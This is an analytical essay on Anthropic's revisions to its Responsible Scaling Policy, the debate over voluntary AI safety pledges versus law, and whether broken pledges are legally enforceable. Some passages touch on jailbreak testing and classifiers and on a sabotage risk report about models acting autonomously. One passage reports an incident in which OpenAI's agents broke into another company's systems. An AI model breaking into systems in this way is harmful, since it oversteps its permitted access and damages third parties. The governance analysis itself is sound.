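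A promise can still constrain its maker even if the maker can revise it. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and it took a year, during which the existing promise had some force. But Anthropic has also made changes much faster. It loosened a requirement for ASL-3 security eight days before announcing that it had put ASL-3 in place. Small changes like that one can determine whether a model is ready for release.

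Outsiders may also get less warning than before, because version 3.0 lets Anthropic publish a new text on the day it takes effect instead of beforehand. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) taking effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The sceptics object to the company's power to make these revisions, whether or not any of them weakened the policy.

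Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended version 3.0 as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage, given that the company had misjudged how the politics would develop. Habryka replied that a company can't find this out by making firm commitments, because a commitment it is only trying out is not firm.

### Answering for a justified breach

Zvi and Habryka both think that Anthropic broke a promise and should be held to account for it, however good its reasons were. Neither argues that it should have kept the promise. Zvi notes that essentially nobody thinks the company should pause merely because it once said it would, if pausing no longer makes sense. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it.

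There is a case for penalizing a lab that breaks a promise even when it has a good reason. The lab judges its own reasons, and it will nearly always find some when a promise becomes hard to keep. If a good reason cancelled the penalty, the penalty would disappear just when it was needed. Zvi describes people's anger as the enforcement mechanism for the RSP, so he was unimpressed when Karnofsky treated the angry reaction to revisions as a problem with making firm commitments.

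Anthropic's responsibility depends partly on who relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, accused the company and its staff of presenting the commitments as firmer than they were in order to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He thought it plausible that they had also used the commitments to attract investors, but could not confirm it. Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He declined to comment on fundraising.

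Aysja wrote that many people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what, and who acted on it. Habryka gave the example of people who told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI. He would answer that China would simply steal the weights, and they would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. He thinks some of them chose worse strategies as a result. Another commenter, who had discussed this level of security with many people in AI policy, had never heard anyone there mention the RSP. There is reasonable evidence that people believed the promise, but much less evidence of what they lost by believing it.

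Anthropic's defenders also point out that it announced the change openly. Williams and Freund set out three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, actually paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option, and Zvi also thinks it is better to break a promise openly than silently.

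The defence is strong against the charge of deceit but weaker on whether Anthropic warned people in time. Thomas recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it. A company can't announce every idea its staff discuss, and Zvi has confirmation that the board approved the change only "very recently". Still, for much of that year outsiders were relying on a promise that the person leading work on the policy wanted to remove.

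Zvi and Habryka want Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" and say instead that it is "intending" to do things. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", but Zvi rejected it. "Intending" describes the Roadmap's goals well but fits the ASL-3 protections less well, since Anthropic says it will maintain them whatever its rivals do and must publish any change to that policy. This is a commitment Anthropic can change, so it is stronger than a plan but weaker than what many readers of the first RSP thought they had.

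### Whether the policy was empty from the start

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, was harsher. He wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the RSP. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty, and to stop being surprised in the same direction each time. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to do an expensive safe thing later "renege as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with a promised ethics board, but he said Google failed to keep its side of that deal.

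A reader on LessWrong asked where Yudkowsky had said in advance that the RSP was empty. The reader had searched his writing, including his 2025 book, with the help of an AI research tool and found plenty of doubt about Anthropic but no such prediction. The reader also objected that a policy can be insufficient without being empty, just as one person's vegan diet does some good without ending animal suffering.

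Habryka replied that he had been in a long conversation with Yudkowsky and Anthropic staff at the 2024 LessOnline conference, where Yudkowsky "pretty clearly made a bunch of predictions of this kind". He said more than 30 people were in the room and asking two or three of them would produce good evidence. The reader agreed that people who had heard the predictions should give Yudkowsky credit, but said everyone else would have to rely on memories of a two-year-old conversation without knowing exactly what he had predicted or how confidently. The reader thought Mikhail Samin, who three months before the change had published an essay calling Anthropic untrustworthy, was in a better position to say "I told you so".

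By the end the two were close to agreement, and the missing text matters mainly to Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. Calling the RSP itself "empty" seems too strong. Zvi, who is critical of the episode, credits the policy with getting ASL-3 safeguards built and with leading OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks. The sceptics have a better case about the pause. Hubinger had once predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

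### Pledges in place of laws

Sceptics also think that pledges weaken the demand for legislation. A government that has collected signatures can claim to have acted, and companies can argue that a law would only duplicate what they already do. Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of using the RSP to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to impose harder regulation. Thomas replied that the aim had instead been to show that such commitments worked, so that governments would be more likely to write them into law.

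Habryka thinks pledges also diverted people who would otherwise have campaigned for laws. In about 2023, people worried about AI could have pressed governments to slow it down directly, for instance by making developers liable for the harm their systems cause. He estimates that around 60% of the field's talent and funding went instead into plans built on conditional promises, including the tests that were supposed to show when the conditions had been met. The figure is his impression, and an employee of METR, one of the main testing organisations, disputed how much talent METR had absorbed.

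Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no appetite for slowing AI down immediately, so the pledges had little to displace. Habryka pointed to SB 1047, a California bill on developers' liability that failed in 2024, as the closest anyone had come. Neither can show what legislators would have done if the labs had promised nothing. But Hubinger, who had firmly defended the RSP, now says people should put less weight on such policies as a route to safety, because they always depended on governments turning them into regulation.

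The White House accord of September 2026 revived the argument. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development and for outside evaluators inside the labs, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. Both companies then signed the accord, which committed them to less than they had just called for in public. Critics added that the leading labs already had most of the controls it described, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". Sceptics see this as an example of displacement, because the companies had asked for binding rules and the president gave them a one-page accord with no penalties.

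Other critics feared that the accord would lead to a law that put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The signatories had themselves raised the idea of a statute that codified the accord's four layers of control. Such a statute would suit six companies that already have the necessary staff, while smaller developers would have to hire them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the labs' safety campaign as a way of locking out competitors. This worry is hard to reconcile with the other one, that the accord would prevent legislation.

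The reception of the accord so far shows that people suspect it of displacing binding regulation, but not that it has done so. Congress was already at an impasse before anyone signed. The FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies the day after the signing, but the investigation had begun weeks earlier, so it is weak evidence of how the accord will affect regulators. Legislators citing the accord as their reason for voting against a bill would be better evidence of displacement.

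### From voluntary practice to regulation

The main reply to the displacement argument is that pledges often come before laws and make them easier to write. Peter Wildeford cites aviation as an example in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay he wrote at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Early airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the foundation for the Federal Aviation Administration's rules.

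Wildeford expects AI to follow a similar path. Individual companies write internal policies such as the RSP, and governments then get companies to agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. The practices that work become normal in the industry, and legislators can make them compulsory if too few companies follow them or they prove insufficient. Wildeford thinks this order is an advantage because rules written before anyone has tried them can backfire. He cites American environmental reviews, which have delayed clean energy projects for years.

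Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and say these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. This counts against the claim that pledges simply replace law. Sceptics can answer that legislators mostly adopted the idea of having a framework, while Anthropic's promise to stop remained voluntary until the company withdrew it. Karnofsky himself says that political will for slowing AI down as needed to make it safe has fallen well short of what he hoped for.

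Wildeford concedes that companies can abandon their promises before anyone makes them compulsory, and that competition pushes them to do so. Aviation also had decades to develop its standards, and he warns that AI may not allow that long. He adds that society can't count on learning from a disaster. He cites the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. That example fits the path from pledge to law rather badly, because a disaster prompted the law.

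If Wildeford is right about the path, Anthropic's revision may have made the next law harder to pass. Karnofsky has argued that governments find it easier to require what companies already do, and Zvi replies that companies should therefore commit to more. Version 3.0 still recommends stronger security for the whole industry, so a legislator can copy that recommendation into a bill. But opponents of the bill can now point out that even Anthropic would not promise to meet the standard on its own.

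## The view that revisable goals do more than rigid promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks a lab gets more done with public goals it may revise than with promises it has to keep. He made the case in February 2026, on the day Anthropic published version 3.0. He was writing for himself, but he has a stake in the company as an employee and as the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei. In 2023 he had worked with the testing organisation METR to develop the idea he was now criticising, the responsible scaling policy, and pitch it to companies.

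### Embarrassment as a motive

Karnofsky says he never saw getting a lab to stop on its own as a core goal of these policies. He mainly wanted them to work as forcing functions, which make people do work they would otherwise put off. If a company has said publicly that a model with a certain ability isn't safe without a certain protection, it will work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short, even if the promise can be broken.

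Under the price model, a lab will build a safeguard if the embarrassment of not building it would cost more than the work. A lab that would pay 50 million dollars to avoid the embarrassment will build a 20-million-dollar safeguard, but would hardly give up a year of sales. On this reasoning, mild penalties can do a lot to make labs keep cheap promises, but almost nothing when the promises are expensive.

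Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword", because they make it harder for a lab to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. The first year of Anthropic's policy, which required tests every three months, provides a small example. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late, and says the delay produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. A critic could fairly complain about the extension, but worse tests delivered on time would probably not have helped anyone.

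### What the ASL-3 standard achieved

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Its two parts address jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse) and theft of the model's weights.

Karnofsky's best evidence is about jailbreaks. He believes that Anthropic's models would be less resistant to them on these weapons topics without something very like the RSP. Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

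Inventing the classifiers was the smaller part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, and keep those systems fast and inexpensive to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure that companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave whoever was coordinating them a public statement of what the company had decided to do. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth the effort.

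Karnofsky is less positive about security. He thinks it was good that the standard led Anthropic to hire and build more, but it also concentrated effort on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it slow to copy a huge file of weights. He worries that staff neglected duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about the target. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower target in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets without the network limits. The amendment of May 2025 settled the disagreement in favour of the lower target by removing sophisticated insiders from the standard.

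All of this is one insider's testimony. There is also no good way to compare Anthropic with a similar lab that had no such policy, because its main competitors soon had safety frameworks too.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic did this work under the old policy, when missing the standard could have delayed a model, so it doesn't clearly show that goals work without the threat of delay. Karnofsky answers that the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who got in the way could expect friction and a complaint to their superiors. That is plausible, but staff who thought a release depended on their cooperation had an extra reason to cooperate, and his account is not enough to separate the two motives.

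### Preparing for ASL-4

The old policy said little about the next level, ASL-4, but people generally took it to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed thieves once its models reached certain abilities. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance the models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be the same.

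He cites the research organisation RAND, which says that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, the level below, so RAND's statement supports him less than it seems to.

By his account, an impossible target motivated nobody. The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared, and staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope they would not need the full standard soon.

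He also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed a threshold and that the safeguards were on track. That incentive against declaring a threshold crossed was one of the company's reasons for the rewrite. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but an insider would find that hard to judge.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, makes Karnofsky's account more credible. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet replace an entry-level AI researcher, a capability that would have triggered the "affirmative case" in the old policy. But it said that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. Karnofsky could cite this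 as an example of a company struggling to tell whether its model had crossed a threshold. A critic could answer that the threshold was useful, since Anthropic wrote the report partly because the model was so close to it.

If a company can't be trusted to judge its own models when a pause depends on the answer, the critic could also propose having someone else judge them instead of removing the pause. Removing it relieves the pressure on the company but also eliminates the reason for wanting an honest answer.

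### Whether labs are in a prisoner's dilemma

Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether Anthropic was announcing that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. If the labs are in that position, a lab that drops its promise to pause could ruin a deal they would all have liked.

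He denies that they are. He thinks some companies he won't name, not far behind the leaders, would treat a competitor's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

This isn't quite enough to make Karnofsky's point, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a one-sided pause. The race differs from a prisoner's dilemma only if those companies would also turn down a joint pause, even one they could verify. Karnofsky seems to believe they would, since he says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, but he gives no evidence about particular companies. Anthropic's official explanation was that it faced a collective action problem, which normally means that everyone would gain by acting together. Both accounts give reasons not to stop alone, but only the official one gives much reason to keep looking for an agreement.

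He also doubts that a pause would work as an alarm. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but also can't convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped at the start of such a period would look deluded and help its competitors raise money and hire.

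Williams and Freund think instead that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Giving up revenue is more convincing than publishing a report. But nobody has tried pausing in the grey zone, so both sides are guessing about its effect.

Karnofsky thinks pausing unilaterally could be right in some circumstances, and he has written a private document about which ones. That may help Anthropic decide, but outsiders can't hold the company to it because they haven't seen it.

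### Which goals to set

He concludes that a public goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that it should still look worth pursuing if circumstances change or a better use for the same effort turns up. Jailbreak resistance was ambitious and proved achievable. ASL-3 security was either ambitious or achievable, depending on how people read it, and the ASL-4 goals were nowhere near achievable. He compares this to a five-kilometre run, in which a runner trying for a personal best will finish faster than one trying for the world record.

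Version 3.0 therefore has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic intends to be "ambitious, yet achievable". When choosing each goal, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought they could do it. They also tried to imagine futures in which they would regret committing to the goal.

The value of achievable goals depends largely on how much modest measures reduce risk. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and he expects modest improvements to help. Someone who believes that only drastic measures would prevent a catastrophe will see little value in a list of achievable goals, because the list would leave those measures out. The old policy started from what would make the risk low and worked back to what a company must do, whereas Karnofsky starts from what the company can do. If that is far less than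 what low risk requires, his method will produce a lot of useful work but leave most of the danger in place.

### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky himself raises the objection that the freedom to do the right thing also lets a company do nothing, and that version 3.0 requires a Roadmap and Risk Reports without requiring them to be any good. Zvi makes the same complaint about the arguments Anthropic has to give for its decisions: "They promise make a good argument. They decide what is a good argument." He also thinks it is a bad sign if a company can't name any red lines.

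Karnofsky replies that strict wording would not help with a company that doesn't care. Such a company would sign, look responsible, and drop the promise as soon as it got in the way. He used to hope that labs would compete to have the strictest policies, but now hopes that some will do good work because their employees believe in it. He hopes the others will then feel pressure to match whatever is visible, because readers can compare one company's actual report with another's.

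The reply works for companies that care a lot and companies that don't care at all. Most labs are probably in between, with some people who want the safeguard and others who want the release. By his own account, the RSP helped the first group get cooperation from the second, and a firmer promise would presumably help the first group more. He admits that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are weaker incentives than the prospect of having to stop training. He hopes that more specific and realistic goals will compensate for this, and says that people inside Anthropic have argued about whether they will.

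As a middle course, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum of staff or money for its Roadmap goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above some level of ability. Neither commitment would force Anthropic to do something impossible, and outsiders would have more to hold it to.

### What it costs to revise a policy

Karnofsky says the sceptics' claim that a company can change its policy whenever it likes isn't "remotely accurate". He points to the year he spent, from February 2025, pressing for version 3.0 of the RSP, which had been his main responsibility since he joined Anthropic full-time that January.

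Taken as an estimate, that is up to a year of a senior employee's main work, plus the time of everyone who had to read drafts, comment and agree. Like the risk to its reputation, this work gives a lab a reason not to change a commitment, and the lab has to do it even if nobody outside notices the change. The work also delays the change. A competitor's surprise release might tempt a lab to drop a safeguard within weeks, but a year of internal argument would outlast most temptations of that kind.

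The estimate is rough because part of the year must have gone into designing the new documents rather than overcoming resistance to dropping the old promise. It also rests on a single case, which was a complete rewrite. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the 29 months up to and including version 3.0, and four more times in the four and a half months after it. The later changes were smaller, and some tightened the policy. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, the power to ask for outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

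Karnofsky wants some friction to remain when labs revise their commitments, though less than he encountered. But friction makes bad promises harder to change as well as good ones. He regards that year as a delay in fixing a harmful policy, while people who relied on the promise to pause could regard it as the only protection they had.

### How Anthropic has graded itself

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on 19 February 2026 and keeps a public log of what became of them (Anthropic, 2026). The log had 12 entries by 19 October. Together with *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive of the original wording, it provides a fairly detailed record.

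| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three unusual, long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two; logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; set no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
| Study the cost of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
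| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly undone |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

Most of this looks good, but the goals varied a lot in difficulty. The two due in April were to write a report and to start something, and Anthropic had said it was highly confident of meeting both. A lab that picks achievable goals will usually meet them, so a high success rate doesn't show much by itself.

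The jailbreak goal is better evidence for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it and had said in advance how it would judge success. It built an automated system and compared it with its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for getting past the classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties took weeks or months. However, the comparison covers only biological weapons, while the original goal also covered chemical ones, and Anthropic assessed the result itself.

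In May, Anthropic postponed its study of extreme security by four and a half months to move the staff to more urgent work, and said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. It kept the goal anyway, and by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The public goal may have acted as a forcing function that kept the project going despite the team's own doubts.

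The retired goal shows a drawback of revisable goals. Anthropic had said it would regularly check a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than intended. Anthropic alone decided that the check was useless, and the next model might have needed it, though Karnofsky could say that a rigid promise would have kept people busy with it for nothing. While the company considers what goal to set next, its only goal listed under alignment, one of the Roadmap's four subjects, is to keep the public constitution up to date.

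There is no evidence in the record that postponing or retiring a goal hurt Anthropic much. Outsiders can still see that it happened, because the log includes the failures and the archive keeps the old wording. However, Anthropic removes sensitive passages from the public Roadmap and shows the full version only to its full-time staff, its board and the Trust.

### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

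Karnofsky expected that Anthropic would find it easier to write honestly about danger once bad news no longer triggered a pause. The company had already practised this in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky co-wrote the report, and METR reviewed it.

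In its first full Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen some unpublished material, and it was hardly a hostile reader, since it had helped Karnofsky develop the whole approach. The claim may still be true, and this was a first attempt. But the episode suggests that removing the threat of a pause doesn't by itself make a company's assessments sound.

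It also suggests that outside review can lead a lab to revise a report. In May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version along lines the two had discussed during the review. Version 3.0 had not required any review of this report, and its narrow conditions for outside review are one reason Williams and Freund say Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

Karnofsky defends requiring review only at a very high level of capability. A reviewer who has seen the company's secrets can criticise it with authority, and the company can't easily answer without revealing them. Truly independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the work. He would still have preferred a somewhat earlier requirement, and says the company ran out of time to refine it.

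Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of one risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but does not replace outside review. The report also lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If the thresholds move between reports, readers will struggle to tell whether the models have become more dangerous or the company has changed what it measures, a drawback of revisable goals that Karnofsky says little about.

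### Whether other labs have followed

Karnofsky's hope for a race to produce the best document depends on other companies publishing similar ones. In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other leading company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. They also worried that competitors would copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

OpenAI instead published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, which it says explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and by August was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

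OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a series of safety reviews. A model has to pass one before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. This system is closer to the old RSP than to a Roadmap, because a model that fails a review has to wait. OpenAI still sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it.

OpenAI says it has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading lab would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like these. The pauses don't clearly disprove his prediction, since they followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and the incident may have mattered more than the policy. Still, they make it harder to argue that a lab in a race will never stop.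 Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are clearly more effective and cost about the same. If OpenAI's gates work better than a list of goals, that promise would give Anthropic a reason to adopt something similar.

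## The view that the law already reaches broken pledges

When the White House announced the first AI commitments in July 2023, it stressed that they were voluntary, and some members of Congress asked for enforceable rules. Lawyers at Kelley Drye replied in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just “Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC could already enforce the commitments. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, likewise argued in 2026 that "voluntary" does not mean beyond the law.

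On this view, a pledge is voluntary only in the sense that a lab can choose whether to make it. Google had no legal duty to promise that it would test its models, but once it had told the public that it would, the ordinary law on false statements applied, as it does to a shop that chooses to offer a money-back guarantee. How much this matters depends on who can sue, what they would have to prove and what a court could order.

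### Promises without a bargain

The public gives a lab nothing in exchange for its pledge to test new models, so there is usually no contract to enforce. A member of the public who sued over skipped tests would probably lose before the court examined whether the lab had skipped them.

The main exception is promissory estoppel, a rule that protects people who reasonably acted on a promise even though they gave nothing for it. In California, the person suing must show that the promise was clear, that her reliance on it was reasonable and foreseeable, and that she lost something as a result. Suppose an engineer turned down a job paying $100,000 more because a lab had promised to pause if its models became too dangerous. If the lab dropped the promise, she might recover some of the pay she gave up. A court would be very unlikely to order the lab to pause, because judges can limit the remedy to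 what fairness requires.

She would have trouble showing that it was reasonable to rely on the policy if it said the company could amend it. Her case might be stronger if staff had described the policy as firmer than its text, as some Anthropic staff did. But she would have to prove what they told her, and the lab's lawyers would ask why she hadn't read the document.

The California Supreme Court considered a similar promise in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). The telephone company had told its managers that it would keep them employed, with retraining if necessary, unless a change materially affected its business plan. It later ended the policy without showing that such a change had happened. The court held that the company could do this if the policy had lasted a reasonable time, the company gave reasonable notice, and employees kept any benefits they had earned. Anthropic also dropped its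 promise to pause without claiming that the situation in its escape clause had arisen. Under *Asmus*, its employees would probably lose a contract claim over the rewrite, though they could dispute whether the notice was reasonable.

A government can get an enforceable promise by offering something in return. In 2025, OpenAI wanted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to clear its restructuring. Bonta cleared it and signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The White House accord also includes a promise to set up a committee, but OpenAI received nothing in return for making it.

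A former CFIUS official makes a similar comparison in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless* (2026). CFIUS is the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks. By law, the conditions it negotiates with companies must be effective and verifiable, and the government must be able to monitor and enforce them. CFIUS can insist on this because the companies want their deals to go through, but the six companies that signed the accord weren't seeking anyone's approval.

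### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI was the most prominent attempt so far to hold a lab to its founding promises. He had donated $38 million to help start OpenAI as a nonprofit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), and he sued in 2024 over its for-profit arm. A donor has a better legal position than the public because he gave money for a stated purpose. At trial, Musk claimed breach of charitable trust (using donations for something other than the charity's purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit it would be unfair to keep).

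On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to sue, and they found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge accepted it and dismissed both claims as untimely. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

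Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jurors and then the judge would have decided whether OpenAI's founders broke promises to Musk if the case had gone further. Because they never reached that question, the outcome doesn't show whether founding promises bind a lab.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI does show how someone who trusts a lab can lose the right to sue it by waiting too long. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reports his testimony that he delayed because he believed Sam Altman's reassurances over the years. A lab that gradually abandons a promise while telling people that nothing important has changed could benefit from the same time limit. OpenAI won, but the trial still did it some harm. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)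 describes testimony about the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023 and the personal journal of co-founder Greg Brockman.

### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, even when no bargain was made. In comments to the FTC in 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that is wary of heavy regulation, set out what the agency must prove. It must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what they decide about a product. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private citizens can't sue under Section 5, but states have almost identical powers under their own laws.

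Kelley Drye applied these rules to the 2023 commitments. Senior people from seven companies had publicly affirmed the commitments, and some of the companies then repeated them on their websites. The lawyers conceded that words such as "prioritizing" left the companies "wiggle room". But they thought the FTC could immediately enforce some of the commitments, such as those to test for listed risks and to report what a model can and can't do.

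The best precedents for this view are cases about other voluntary schemes. The FTC has repeatedly acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two sets of rules for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. Companies chose whether to join, but they could not claim to comply and then ignore the rules. The FTC also judges the overall impression a statement gives an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute.

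These cases are weaker support than they look, because most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements and courts have seldom had to rule on the theory. Materiality could also be a problem. If business customers don't much care about tests for biological weapons risk, a false statement about those tests would not have affected what they bought. Under its policy, the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, which partly answers this objection. It would have an easier case against a lab that uses its caution to sell its products.

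A promise about the future isn't false just because the company later breaks it. The legal case against the company is stronger if it never intended to keep the promise, or if it kept telling people it was keeping the promise after it had stopped. A lab takes more legal risk by writing "we test every model before release" than by writing "we plan to test future models", because the first statement becomes false as soon as the lab releases an untested model.

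A company that changes a pledge before departing from it usually avoids this problem, but not always. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. It settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A company can change its promises about what it will do next, but perhaps not for people who have already given it something in reliance on them. It is hard to say who has relied on a safety framework in this way. The closest example might be a customer who paid for a year's service partly because of the framework.

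The FTC's usual first remedy is an order not to repeat the conduct, often with years of outside assessments. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, it has been much harder for the agency to get money for consumers in a first case under Section 5 alone. Large penalties come mainly from breaking an order. Facebook paid no fine when it settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A lab that broke a safety pledge could probably expect a mild penalty at first and a severe one only if it then violated the order.

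### What the FTC is doing now

In 2023 Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the AI commitments. Three years later the agency hadn't announced a case against a leading lab for breaking one. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the FTC to drop theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". In line with the plan, the FTC cancelled an order in December 2025 against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could have used to produce fake reviews.

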